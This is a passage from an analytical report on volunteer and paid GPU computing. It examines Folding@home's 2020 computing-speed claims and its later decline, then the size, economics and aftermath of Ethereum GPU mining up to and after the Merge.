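But the assumed speeds were deliberately low. Zimmerman and colleagues note that a GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, can reach 5 native teraFLOP/s, three times the speed they assumed for the average GPU. An Intel processor from 2013 reaches 0.046 teraFLOP/s per core, more than three times their figure for CPUs. The table shows how much the total depends on these assumptions.

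| Machines counted | Assumed speed of each | Native exaFLOP/s | x86-equivalent exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day window: 280,000 GPUs, 4.8 million cores | Low speeds used by Zimmerman and colleagues | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| The same machines | GTX 980 and 2013 Intel processor | 1.62 | 3.18 |
| 50-day window on 25 March: 435,563 GPUs, 4.63 million cores | Low speeds used by Zimmerman and colleagues | 0.79 | 1.60 |

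For the native total to reach 1 exaFLOP/s, GPUs would have had to average about 3.4 teraFLOP/s, two thirds of the speed of a GTX 980. Many gaming computers in 2020 had cards at least that fast. But the 5 teraFLOP/s figure used for the GTX 980 is close to its theoretical maximum, and the calculation also assumes that every machine counted was working all the time. A computer that returned one work unit in three days counts as much toward the total as one that never stopped. The network quite possibly passed a native exaflop at some point, but the available counts don't establish it.

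The project's website used the 50-day window in the last row of the table. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces the website's figures for 25 March, which were 0.77 native and 1.55 x86-equivalent exaFLOP/s. Applying the speeds in Zimmerman and colleagues' paper to the same machines gives 1.60, about 3 per cent above the website's x86 figure. The website and the paper therefore used nearly the same assumptions about each device, and the gap between 1.01 and 1.55 comes almost entirely from counting more GPUs.

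The website's total rose to 2.43 exaFLOP/s by 12 April. At the March ratio of speed to GPUs, that implies about 680,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as in the paper's three-day count. The 50-day window on 12 April went back to 22 February, before most of the new volunteers had arrived, so the count still included almost everyone who had tried the software and given up. If the two counts peaked at around the same time, fewer than half of the GPUs listed as active on the website were taking part in any three-day period.

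The website's total speed was an estimate based on the number of machines. In an older forum thread, *Number of active folders going down?*, a volunteer who posts as Rattledagger explained that the project multiplied the number of machines of each type by a constant, so a slow old graphics card counted for as much as the fastest new one. Sudden jumps could also be misleading. In another thread, *F@H OS Stats*, TomJohnson recorded an increase from 0.099 to 0.958 x86-equivalent exaFLOP/s in March 2020, but the project had changed the format of the page overnight. Much of the tenfold rise must have come from recruitment that the old page had failed to show, or from a change in the counting method.

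### The comparison with Summit

The claim that Folding@home was five times as fast as Summit comes from comparing 1.01 x86-equivalent exaFLOP/s with Summit's theoretical peak of 0.2 exaFLOP/s. Shilov calculated that it was ten times as fast by comparing the website's total with the 0.149 exaFLOP/s that Summit achieved on a standard test. Comparing Folding@home's native estimate of 0.53 exaFLOP/s with Summit's theoretical peak gives a ratio of only 2.6.

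The native ratio is the fairest of the three because Summit also gets most of its speed from GPUs, so converting its operations to x86 equivalents would have raised its figure for protein simulation too. But even the native ratio mixes two levels of precision. Summit's figure is for 64-bit numbers, whereas the GTX 980's 5 teraFLOP/s is for 32-bit numbers, and gaming cards are many times slower at 64 bits. Folding@home was therefore never an exascale machine by the 64-bit standard that supercomputer builders use, though the lower precision did little harm to the science because protein simulations can do most of their arithmetic at 32 bits.

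Folding@home and Summit couldn't have been compared directly on the standard supercomputer test, because the test is tightly coupled and Folding@home's machines couldn't have run it. A useful comparison would have been how much protein simulation each could complete in a day, with Summit also running many separate simulations.

The comparison does show how much arithmetic volunteers could supply for work that suited their computers. The supercomputers that IBM helped bring together for COVID-19 research had a combined speed of 0.33 exaFLOP/s. Even the low native estimate for Folding@home is 1.6 times as high, and the project assembled that hardware within a few months without buying any of it.

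### What the simulations found

Zimmerman and colleagues report more than 0.1 seconds of simulated time, and the 36 sets of simulations they list total 0.115 seconds. A modern set for a single protein often covers a few microseconds. Bowman estimates that one laptop would have needed about 58,000 years to simulate the total time, assuming an average protein. Simulated time is only a rough measure of the work, because larger systems take more calculation per step. The Spike simulation contained about 443,000 atoms and covered 1.1 milliseconds, while the simulation of a small piece of another viral protein contained 24,000 atoms and covered 10.9 milliseconds.

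The Spike has to open before it can attach to a human cell. In the simulations it opened much further than it had in laboratory images, which explained how some antibodies could bind to parts that had seemed buried. The researchers also found that the Spike of the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak opened more readily than SARS-CoV-2's. The Spike of NL63, a milder coronavirus, opened so rarely that the simulations never showed it in a shape that could attach to a cell. The researchers suggested, based on only these three viruses, that a Spike which stays closed hides better from the immune system but has to bind more tightly to human cells when it does open. The prediction that the Spike opens widely has held up well, and in 2025 Folding@home published a post headed "Experimental confirmation of spike dynamics".

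The simulations also revealed "cryptic" pockets, hollows that are missing from laboratory images of a protein but appear as it moves. A drug that binds in one might disable the protein. The paper lists 52 pockets, including nine in human proteins, though a few may be duplicates because some viral proteins appear both alone and as part of a complex. One pocket in the protein Nsp16 looked especially promising. It also occurs in the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, but not in human proteins that do a similar job, so a drug aimed at it might work against several coronaviruses with few side effects.

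Finding a pocket is only an early step in developing a drug. Folding@home also worked with the COVID Moonshot, an international effort to develop a patent-free antiviral against the virus's main protease, an enzyme it needs to reproduce. By the end of 2020, the Moonshot had begun testing compounds in animals. Nearly five years after the surge, Folding@home's *Happy new year 2025!* still referred only to a "potential coronavirus treatment", which the project had published just over a year earlier, and said that work on antivirals was continuing.

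According to Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026), a team at Microsoft also used the data to train a generative AI model that imitates protein simulations with a fraction of the computation. Folding@home now uses that model in its own research. The project regards predicting a protein's structure as largely solved by AI, and concentrates on how proteins move.

### Participation after the peak

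In the spring of 2020 Bowman hoped that the new volunteers would stay to work on cancer and Ebola. Kirk Pearson, who had kept a list of volunteer projects for more than a decade, told IPS News that many would leave once COVID-19 was out of the headlines, but that many others would become long-term volunteers. Many did leave, as Pearson predicted, but few of the newcomers seem to have stayed.

The timing of the decline is uncertain because the project keeps no historical record of its totals, according to muziqaz in the March 2025 forum thread *Historical TFLOPS stats*. Muziqaz recalls that enthusiasm lasted about a month, until people received their first electricity bills. That is one person's memory, but it fits the figures for one large team, based at the technology website AnandTech. The team's active users peaked at 1,481 on 19 April 2020, according to StefanR5R in *Folding@Home January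 TeAm record run 2026*. One reader of Hackaday's article had also left Folding@home years earlier because of power bills, and came back for the pandemic.

By March 2023 the network's total was about 30 petaFLOP/s, between 1 and 3 per cent of the peak, depending on the unit. On 31 October 2025 it was 12.9 native and 24.8 x86-equivalent petaFLOP/s. The difference between those totals comes only from the GPUs, since processor cores count the same in both, so it is possible to work out roughly how many GPUs there were:

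(24,800 − 12,900) / (3.53 − 1.672) ≈ 6,400

The same calculation for 25 March 2020 gives 423,000 GPUs, within 3 per cent of the website's number, so the method seems sound as long as the project hasn't changed its assumed speeds. About 98.5 per cent of the GPUs the website counted in late March 2020 have since gone. The calculation gives about 28,000 GPUs for the website's figures from before the jump in March 2020. The project therefore has less than a quarter of the GPUs it had near the start of the surge, though that earlier count may already include some early recruits.

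Participation has been fairly steady at this lower level. In the 2025 forum thread, BobWilliams757 put the number of active users at mostly 8,000 to 12,000 since the pandemic boom ended, counting anyone who completes at least one work unit a week. LAR.SYSTEMS's *We Are Everything Folding@Home*, a third-party statistics site, showed 9,361 active participants in April 2026. There were about 30,000 in January 2020, though the two counts may define active users differently.

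The remaining volunteers each do far more work. According to *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026), a thread with the same title on another forum, AnandTech's team had only 40 or 41 active members a day in late January 2026 but was averaging 913 million points a day, enough to beat its best month if they kept it up. That record was set in January 2024, so even then the team was scoring more points than at the height of the pandemic, when it had many times as many members. Points overstate the increase in computing because the project gives a bonus for returning work quickly, which favours new and expensive GPUs. The website's FLOP/s total understates it if the site still assumes the same speed for every GPU. Folding@home has certainly lost nearly all the machines that joined in 2020, but its computing power has probably fallen less than the drop from 2.43 exaFLOP/s to 24.8 petaFLOP/s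 suggests.

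## Ethereum mining from 2015 to 2022: millions of GPUs working for pay

Probably well over 10 million GPUs were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2022, compared with a few hundred thousand running Folding@home at its height. Ethereum attracted GPU owners by paying them, and mining was far easier to divide among separate machines than protein simulation.

### Proof of work

Ethereum launched on 30 July 2015. Thousands of computers, rather than a bank, keep copies of its ledger of who has paid whom, and they add new transactions in batches called blocks. They have to agree on who may add the next block, and a simple vote would fail because one person could pose as a million computers. Until September 2022, Ethereum used proof of work, a lottery in which each ticket requires a little computing.

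A miner runs a short summary of a proposed block and a freely chosen number, called a nonce, through a hash function. The function is a fixed procedure whose output looks random, so the only way to find out what result a nonce gives is to try it. The miner tries nonces until a result falls below a target, then publishes the block and receives new coins, called ether. The hash rate is the number of nonces tried per second.

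*Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) explains that the software adjusts the target so that somebody wins about every 13 seconds. When the number of machines doubles, each guess becomes half as likely to win. The extra hardware makes it more expensive for an attacker to take over the ledger, but the network processes no more transactions than before. Nobody can observe the total hash rate directly, so analysts calculate it by dividing the average number of guesses a block requires by the time between blocks.

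Each guess is independent of the others, so adding machines shortens the wait for a winning one, just as it speeds up Folding@home's separate simulations. Unlike Folding@home, mining doesn't need a server to collect results between rounds.

### Why memory set the speed

Bitcoin's hash function needs only simple arithmetic, and from about 2013 ASICs, chips built for a single task, replaced GPUs in Bitcoin mining. Ethereum's designers wanted owners of ordinary GPUs to stay competitive, so they designed a mining algorithm, Ethash, in which each guess depends on reading memory. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash* describes the algorithm.

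1. Every 30,000 blocks, or about four and a half days, the miner's software fills a large table with random-looking data. The table took up about 1 gigabyte at launch and grew by 8 megabytes each time, so by September 2022 it had passed 5 gigabytes.
2. For each guess, the GPU hashes the block's summary and the nonce to get a starting value.
3. That value determines which 128-byte row of the table the GPU reads. The GPU mixes the row into the value, and the result determines the next row. It does this 64 times.
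4. A last hash turns the result into the number that has to fall below the target.

One guess therefore reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. The table is too big for the small, fast memory inside the processor, so the rows have to come from the card's main memory. Dividing that memory's bandwidth by 8,192 gives the highest possible hash rate. For Nvidia's RTX 3090, a top gaming card with a bandwidth of 936 gigabytes per second, the sum is

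936,000,000,000 / 8,192 ≈ 114 million guesses per second.

A member of the MacRumors forum did this calculation and got 107 million guesses per second from a real card. Peddie's *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales* gives 120 to 130 million, and Wilson's *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (2022) uses an average of 121 million from a benchmark site. Memory bandwidth limits a card's rate, but miners often ran the memory above its rated speed, and 121 million guesses per second needs only 6 per cent more than the rated bandwidth. Wilson's figures for two other cards also suggest that memory sets the limit. The RTX 3070 has a faster processor than the RTX 3060 Ti but the same memory bandwidth, and the two cards make 62 million and 60 million guesses per second.

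The hash rate thus measures memory bandwidth. Ethash uses only whole numbers, so a mining network performs no FLOPs while mining, and estimating its potential FLOP/s from its hash rate requires knowing which cards are in it.

Manufacturers such as Innosilicon and Linzhi eventually produced ASICs for Ethereum. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates cryptocurrencies' electricity use, these ASICs were not much more efficient than GPUs until shortly before mining stopped.

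### How a pool coordinates strangers

A card making 100 million guesses per second in September 2022 would have found a block once every 3.6 years on average, and had a 37 per cent chance of finding none in that time. Most miners preferred a steadier income and joined a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' guesses and shares out the reward. A typical pool works like this:

1. The pool's server prepares a block that pays the reward to the pool, and sends every miner the block's 32-byte summary.
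2. Each miner searches a different range of nonces. A nonce has 8 bytes, and if the server fixes the first three of them, it can hand out 16.8 million separate ranges. A card making 100 million guesses per second would need three hours to exhaust one, but a new block normally replaces the job within seconds.
3. The miner reports any nonce whose result falls below a target much easier than the network's. This partial solution is called a share.
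4. The server checks the share and credits the miner. If the result also happens to meet the network's target, the pool publishes the block and collects the reward.
5. The pool pays its miners in proportion to their shares, after taking a fee.

Suppose one guess in 4 billion qualifies as a share. The same card then finds a share about every 40 seconds, or 2,160 a day, and luck changes the daily total by only about 2 per cent. The shares prove how much work the miner has done, although nearly all of them are useless to Ethereum.

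A miner can't fake a share, because the server repeats the one guess that the miner reports. The server can do this without the 5-gigabyte table by rebuilding the few rows involved from a cache of less than 100 megabytes. The check reads about 2 megabytes. The miner had to read about 33 terabytes to find the share, some 16 million times as much. A miner also can't steal a winning nonce from the pool, because the block's summary depends on the address that receives the reward, so changing the address changes the result of every guess.

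A miner can still sabotage a pool by submitting ordinary shares and throwing away the winning ones, which costs the pool money. But the saboteur earns nothing extra, and the pool can detect the sabotage statistically if the miner is large enough.

Mining in a pool sends very little data over the internet. If each message is 300 bytes, a card that receives a job every 13 seconds and sends a share every 40 seconds exchanges less than 3 megabytes a day with the pool. In the same day, the card reads about 71 petabytes (71 billion megabytes) from its own memory. Latency also matters little. A delay of 35 milliseconds in hearing about a new block wastes about 0.3 per cent of the time between blocks, though miners still chose nearby servers to keep the loss small. If a machine disappears, the pool loses only that machine's future guesses.

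Pools could therefore grow very large. McDonald found that F2Pool's share of Ethereum's hash rate rose from around 8 per cent to nearly 25 per cent after China tightened its rules on cryptocurrency in September 2021. F2Pool didn't own most of the hardware in its pool, and controlled only which block it worked on. The miners ran their own software and could switch to another pool by changing a server address.

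### How many GPUs there were

Ethereum's hash rate was 874 trillion guesses per second on 6 September 2022, nine days before the Merge ended Ethereum mining (Harper and Vera, 2022, *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?*). The number of GPUs this implies depends on the average card's speed.

| Average guesses per second | GPUs needed | Kind of fleet this implies |
|---|---|---|
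| 30 million | 29 million | Mostly old mid-range cards |
| 45 million | 19 million | Old and new cards mixed |
| 100 million | 9 million | Nearly all top cards from 2020 or later |

The middle row fits the evidence best. McDonald looked at Nanopool, a large pool where some miners had named their machines after the hardware inside. Those machines averaged 0.38 million guesses per second for each watt, and the median card in a large set of benchmarks drew 109 watts. Together, these figures give 41 million guesses per second per card, or about 21 million cards. Harper and Vera's average of 2.55 joules per million guesses, based on business data from the mining company Luxor, gives about 20 million cards. Both estimates use the 109 watts, so they are only partly independent, and the benchmarks may not reflect what people owned.

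Statistics from HiveOS, a program for managing mining machines, also suggest that miners used a mix of old and new cards. In November 2021, Nvidia made 55 per cent of the cards on the system. The Radeon RX 580, from 2017, made up a third of the AMD cards, and the RTX 3070, from 2020, made up 17 per cent of the Nvidia cards. With that many old cards, the fleet could hardly have averaged 100 million guesses per second per card.

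Published counts of the GPUs mining Ethereum are rare. Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), a personal blog post, puts the number at "roughly 20 million" but doesn't explain the estimate.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance approached the hardware from the side of profit. Its researchers listed about 100 mining devices and assumed that everyone paid $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. A device stayed on the list for a given day if

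income per guess ≥ electricity price per joule / guesses per joule,

and if its memory could hold the table. They then assumed that miners used all the surviving models in equal numbers. Neumueller, in *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin*, reports the result for 14 September 2022, which was 2.44 gigawatts. Removing the allowances for cooling, power supplies and other parts leaves 1.94 gigawatts for the chips themselves, enough for about 18 million cards at 109 watts each.

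This is weak confirmation, because the Cambridge estimate starts from the same hash rate. The profit test also excluded few devices in 2022, when miners were earning around $20 million a day, according to The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022). At that income, a device needed only about 0.1 million guesses per joule to cover its electricity, and typical hardware had already reached 0.17 million in 2015. Memory size must have excluded more old cards than electricity costs did. Equal weighting is even harder to defend, because it gives a rare model the same share as one that sold in the millions. The Cambridge researchers list it among the limitations of their model.

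All these counts are based on GPUs producing the whole hash rate. Linzhi advertised an ASIC that made 2,600 million guesses per second, the same as 58 average cards, so a modest number of these machines could replace many GPUs. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the hash rate came from ASICs. If it was 10 per cent, the middle row's estimate of 19 million cards falls to 17.5 million, and if it was 30 per cent, to 13.6 million.

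Sales figures suggest a smaller fleet. In *Cryptocurrency mining use of AIBs*, Peddie estimated that miners had bought 4.5 million graphics cards since the beginning of 2015. In a later article, Peddie estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 in the first quarter of 2021. Even if they had kept up that pace until the middle of 2022, the total would be fewer than 9 million cards, some of which would have worn out or no longer had enough memory to hold the table. But the sales model leaves out people who mined on the card in their gaming PC, and the total omits purchases made between the periods the two estimates cover. It is more likely that sales estimates miss millions of cards than that the average card was as fast as an RTX 3080.

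An estimate of 14 to 20 million GPUs mining in early September 2022 seems reasonable. McDonald's estimate of the network's power use peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on 13 May 2022, about a third above its level on the eve of the Merge, so several million cards had probably stopped before the Merge ended Ethereum mining.

### What drew the hardware in

The price of ether rose from about $240 in mid-2020 to a peak of about $4,000 in May 2021. Wilson compared what four Nvidia cards earned on 2 September 2021 with the average resale price of unused cards that summer. The last two columns show the price divided by the daily income, first for the resale price and then for Nvidia's launch price.

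| Card | Income per day | Resale price | Days to pay back | Days at launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $14.55 | $2,308 | 159 | 103 |
| RTX 3080 | $11.75 | $1,661 | 141 | 59 |
| RTX 3070 | $7.42 | $1,103 | 149 | 67 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $5.55 | $1,027 | 185 | 72 |

The income for the RTX 3060 Ti looks like an error or a figure for a slower version of the card. The card makes 97 per cent as many guesses as the RTX 3070 and should have earned about $7.20, which would cut its payback time to 142 days. Electricity makes only a small difference. An RTX 3090 and its share of the power supply's losses used about 7.5 kilowatt-hours a day, or $0.75 at the Cambridge price.

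So a buyer could expect to get the money back in about five months and still own the card. An RTX 3090 earned in a few hours what Anderson thought a home computer's time was worth in a month.

Companies made the same calculation. In 2021 the Canadian firm Hut 8 spent $30 million on GPUs that could together compute 1.6 trillion hashes per second. At Wilson's rates, the GPUs would have paid for themselves in 156 days. Ethereum's developers were then planning to end mining in the first half of 2022, so Hut 8 was partly betting that they would miss that date, and they did.

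The income didn't last. By May 2022 an RTX 3080 Ti made about $3.50 a day and needed nearly a year to pay for itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. In September 2022 miners across the network earned $20 million a day, or about $1 for a card of average speed, before electricity. Mining was still profitable on most cards, but buying a new one no longer made sense as an investment.

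Even at that reduced level, miners were earning at a rate of more than $7 billion a year. A scientific project or a company that wanted the same GPUs would have had to offer their owners about as much. Ethereum could pay that much because most of the pay was newly created ether, so the cost fell on everyone who held or bought the currency.

### Shortages and the miners' share of sales

By the middle of 2021, graphics cards had sold out almost everywhere. Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021) found new models selling second-hand for 2 to 3.5 times their list price. How much miners contributed to the shortage and high prices is disputed.

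Peddie, an analyst who has tracked graphics-card shipments since 1985, estimated that miners and speculators took about 25 per cent of the cards shipped in the first quarter, worth around $500 million. Peddie compared sales of separate graphics cards with sales of desktop PCs and found that the ratio had jumped from one card for every four PCs to one for every two. Since serious miners build their own machines and don't buy PCs, Peddie attributed the excess to them. But gamers who put new cards into old PCs also raise the ratio, and in early 2021 many people were stuck at home with a new generation of cards on sale. Peddie acknowledged that shortages had made the model less precise than in 2017.

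The consultancy Bitpro estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs over 18 months and bought about 10 per cent of the supply of discrete GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*. This percentage doesn't necessarily conflict with Peddie's, because Peddie's model covers only mid-range and expensive desktop cards in a single quarter, and miners had little use for other cards. Cibean, in *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards*, adds that Bitpro's total excludes cards that gamers used for mining on the side. Bitpro buys and refurbishes mining hardware, so it knows the market well but also has an interest in it.

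Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that gaming sales would probably have been the same without cryptocurrency because supply was limited, according to GameSpot's *Nvidia Doesn't Believe Crypto Mining Is The Reason For GPU Shortages*. That may well be true of Nvidia's revenue, since it could sell every card it made. But without miners, gamers might have paid less and received more of the cards.

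Wilson tested the connection between ether and graphics card prices using daily data from June to September 2021. When ether rose by 1 per cent, the resale price of the RTX 3080 rose by 0.22 per cent and that of the RTX 3060 Ti by 0.19 per cent. These two cards offered the most hash rate for the money, so Wilson concluded that miners were setting the cards' prices. The RTX 3070 and 3090 showed no significant link to ether. Even for the RTX 3080, ether explained less than 8 per cent of the daily price movement. Supply problems may also have affected prices, since the pandemic had closed factories and some components cost up to 70 per cent more than at the start of the year.

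### Nvidia's attempt to limit mining

In February 2021 Nvidia tried to separate its gaming customers from its mining customers. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the software for its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the card's hash rate by about half. For miners, the company introduced a separate line of cards, called CMP, without display outputs. Its rival AMD did not limit mining on its cards.

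The limiter failed within weeks because of Nvidia's own mistake. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that the company released a test driver that left out part of the restriction, so RTX 3060s could mine at full speed again. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it.

In May the company extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, wrote that these would be labelled "Lite Hash Rate" and that cards already sold would keep their full speed. Within a few months 80 per cent of the gaming cards Nvidia shipped had the limiter, according to DVHardware's *NVIDIA sold fewer Crypto mining GPUs than expected*.

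This second version held up better. Programmers recovered about 70 per cent of the full speed, and one program used the idle 30 per cent to mine a different coin at the same time. In May 2022 the company NiceHash finally restored full speed on almost every model. When Tom's Hardware tested NiceHash's software on an RTX 3080 Ti, the hash rate rose from 77 million to about 109 million hashes per second. A newer version of the limiter still worked on two models, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080.

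Nvidia had therefore slowed most of its new cards for about a year, during the most profitable part of the boom, but the slowed cards could still make money. At half speed, an RTX 3080 would have earned almost $6 a day in the summer of 2021, several times the cost of its electricity, and a miner who managed to buy one at the launch price would have recovered the money in four months. Miners showed only moderate interest in the CMP cards, and Nvidia sold $266 million worth in one quarter of 2021, when it had expected to sell $400 million. McDonald estimates that the cards behind the $526 million in sales Nvidia had reported by November would provide about 28 trillion guesses per second, or 3 per cent of the network's hash rate in September 2022.

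The limiter also shows that such a restriction has to be narrow to leave a chip useful for everything else. It detected the pattern of one algorithm, so miners could evade it by disguising the pattern or switching to another coin.

### Who held the cards

Ethereum's miners ranged from people with a gaming PC to publicly traded companies. The Block wrote in September 2022 that small-scale and individual miners still made up most of the network, but gave no figures. One hobby miner it interviewed paid about $0.08 per kilowatt-hour and had kept 99 per cent of the ether they had mined.

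The best data are McDonald's, which cover around 69,000 machines active each day on Nanopool in late 2021. Machines below 100 million guesses per second, which probably had one card each, made up 31 per cent of the machines but supplied only 3 per cent of the hash rate. Those between 100 and 350 million supplied 22 per cent, and those above 350 million supplied 74 per cent. Most of the mining therefore took place on purpose-built machines rather than on gaming PCs with a single card.

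McDonald's data show how people grouped their cards into machines, but not how many machines each person had, so they don't establish that companies owned 74 per cent of the network. A typical machine had about six cards and used around 750 watts, less than many electric heaters. Its owner could be an enthusiast with several in a garage or a company with ten thousand. Some miners also gave many machines the same name, so that they appeared as one. Nanopool's users were nearly all in Europe, and the biggest farms may have used other pools.

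The large companies whose holdings are known each seem to have had only a small share of the network. Hive, another Canadian company, had 6.5 trillion guesses per second in September 2022, equivalent to roughly 140,000 cards of average speed and 0.7 per cent of the network. Hut 8's purchase amounted to another 0.2 per cent. BIT Mining used ASICs. Some private farms may have been larger, since one name on Nanopool appeared to encode a position in a hall by row and section. However, no available source identifies an owner with even a few per cent of the network.

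Ownership was therefore probably dispersed, with much of the hardware held by people who had between a few machines and a few hundred. These owners were much more businesslike than Folding@home's volunteers. They watched their income daily, and many kept their cards in racks with cheap electricity. This makes such owners easier to reach with an offer of money, but also quicker to leave when the money stops.

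### What China's ban revealed

On 21 May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Neumueller compares the highest daily hash rate before the crackdown with the lowest after it. Bitcoin's fell by 71.1 per cent, or 53.1 per cent when averaged over seven days to remove random variation. Ethereum's fell by only 25.5 per cent, from 611 to 455 trillion guesses per second.

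Neumueller takes this as a sign that Ethereum mining was less concentrated in China. That is probably right, but the fall may understate China's share. Miners elsewhere were installing new cards as fast as they could buy them, which would have hidden part of the loss. Some Chinese miners may also have kept mining, since a six-card machine in a flat is much harder to find than a warehouse of Bitcoin ASICs. McDonald found that 40 per cent of internet look-ups of 11 mining pools' addresses came from China in May 2021. Look-ups are a poor measure of hash rate, because one can serve a single card or a whole farm. Still, they also suggest a share above a quarter.

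At 45 million guesses per second per card, the drop corresponds to about 3.5 million GPUs going offline. Ethereum kept running. Its software made winning easier until blocks arrived at the usual rate, and nobody had to reassign any work. By the end of the year, Ethereum's hash rate was well above its level before the ban, while Bitcoin's was still below its earlier peak.

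## What happened to the mining GPUs after September 2022

Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022. People who add blocks to its ledger now deposit 32 ether, worth about $50,600 at the time of the change, instead of using hardware to compete with each other. The change ended the main paid use of between 14 and 20 million GPUs that morning.

This was close to a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition and lets researchers observe what follows. The cards still worked, and their owners were used to earning money from them and wanted to continue. Within three months OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and demand for AI chips rose sharply. If idle GPUs move easily to new work, they should have moved then. The experiment wasn't clean, because everybody knew the date in advance and some owners had already sold their cards.

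### Room on other coins

An owner could mine another coin, sell the cards, store them and wait, rent them out for AI or rendering work, or scrap them. Switching coins took the least effort. A hobby miner told The Block that he planned to try several small coins and sell the cards later if that failed. Another miner said he would pause his machines if they lost money, but wouldn't get rid of them.

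The other coins had little to pay out. The main ones together gave miners just over $1 million a day, against Ethereum's $20 million, and newcomers only divide that sum among more machines. Mining with an average machine stops paying when

network hash rate = income per second / (joules per guess × electricity price per joule).

A week before the Merge, Harper and Vera estimated that, with electricity at $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, other networks had room for another 139 trillion guesses per second, or 16 per cent of Ethereum's 874 trillion. An executive at the mining company Luxor gave The Block an estimate of about 100 trillion. Both forecasts come from Luxor's data, so their rough agreement adds little support to either. Just after the Merge, the mining pool f2pool (2022) estimated that 20 per cent of the GPU hash rate could stay in the longer term.

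*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2023) provides the best measurement of what happened. The researchers examined the 100 most valuable coins that still used mining and picked out those whose hash rate visibly jumped. These coins use different algorithms, and a guess takes more work on some than on others, so the researchers collected benchmarks for 12 popular cards and compared each card's speed on the new algorithm with its speed on Ethereum's.

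On the coin Ergo, for instance, the median card made 1.94 times as many guesses per second as on Ethereum, and the card with the highest ratio made 2.45 times as many. Ergo's hash rate rose by 123 trillion guesses per second, which is equivalent to 50 trillion on Ethereum when divided by 2.45, or 64 trillion when divided by 1.94. Kiffer and colleagues mostly used the larger divisor, so their totals are lower limits. They then used block data to calculate hourly hash rates, up to 1 March 2023, for the five networks that had taken nearly all the increase.

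| Forecast or measurement | Trillion guesses per second | Share of Ethereum's hash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by Luxor's executive | about 100 | 11% |
| Forecast by Harper and Vera | 139 | 16% |
| Measured peak on 15 September 2022 | at least 358 | 41% |
| Measured on 1 March 2023 | at least 105 | 12% |

The forecasts were far too low for the first day and about right for the fifth month. They estimated how many machines could mine at a profit, but many mined at a loss on the first day. Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot of Ethereum, took about 63 per cent of the hash rate that moved. Its hash rate reached 308 trillion guesses per second, more than Harper and Vera thought average hardware could sustain even with electricity at $0.03.

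Haig gave a lower figure in *Proof of Work Mining Craters After Ethereum's Merge*, writing within a week of the Merge that less than a third of the hash rate had moved. This could be consistent with the ETH Zurich result, since the peak lasted only a few days, but it understates the share of machines that tried another coin, which was at least two fifths.

By March 2023, miners earned about an eighth as much per guess as they had on Ethereum. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts by people who kept mining anyway because they were betting that the coins' prices would rise, were heating their homes with the machines, or mined out of conviction. This evidence is anecdotal, but profit alone is unlikely to have kept so many people mining.

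If GPUs supplied all of the remaining 12 per cent, about 2 million cards were still mining. The true number was probably lower, because Ethereum's ASICs could mine Ethereum Classic without modification, and f2pool reported that most of them had moved there. These ASICs used less electricity per guess than the average GPU, so they could keep mining after GPUs had to stop.

### One card's income

Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) reports a test of an RTX 3090 on the day of the Merge. The card had been grossing about $2.80 a day in a PC that drew 400 watts, including 330 for the card. The PC used 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost $0.96 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

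| What the card mined | Income per day | Electricity for the PC | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, before the Merge | $2.80 | $0.96 | $1.84 |
| Ergo's algorithm, through the broker NiceHash | $0.65 | $0.96 | −$0.31 |
| Ethereum Classic, through NiceHash | $0.33 | $0.96 | −$0.63 |
| Ergo directly, with the card tuned to 260 watts | $1.35 | $0.79 | $0.56 |

With earnings of $0.65 a day, the owner would have needed electricity below 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour to break even. Putting six cards in one machine spreads the 70 watts used by the rest of the machine among them, but the electricity for the cards alone would still have cost more than they earned.

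The last row is a profit calculator's estimate, not a test result, and it looks too optimistic. On about the same day, f2pool wrote that no GPU could mine Ergo at a profit. Ergo's software was also slow to adjust its mining difficulty. When large miners joined, the difficulty rose sharply, and Kiffer and colleagues found that mining Ergo was deeply unprofitable for long periods until the network changed its rules.

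A year earlier the same card had earned $14.55 a day. Most of the fall in income had therefore happened before the Merge, which is one reason the second-hand market also reacted before it.

### Prices and the cards nobody traced

The average price of a used RTX 3090 on eBay fell by 68 per cent in the year to September 2022, according to Harper and Vera. A fall of that size from the card's summer 2021 price of $2,308 would bring it to about $740. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reported that many cards had halved in price since January. Mark D'Aria, who runs the used-GPU dealer Bitpro, expected prices to keep falling by 5 to 10 per cent a week for some time. He thought that owners who had always meant to sell had already done so, and that the rest were waiting to see what happened.

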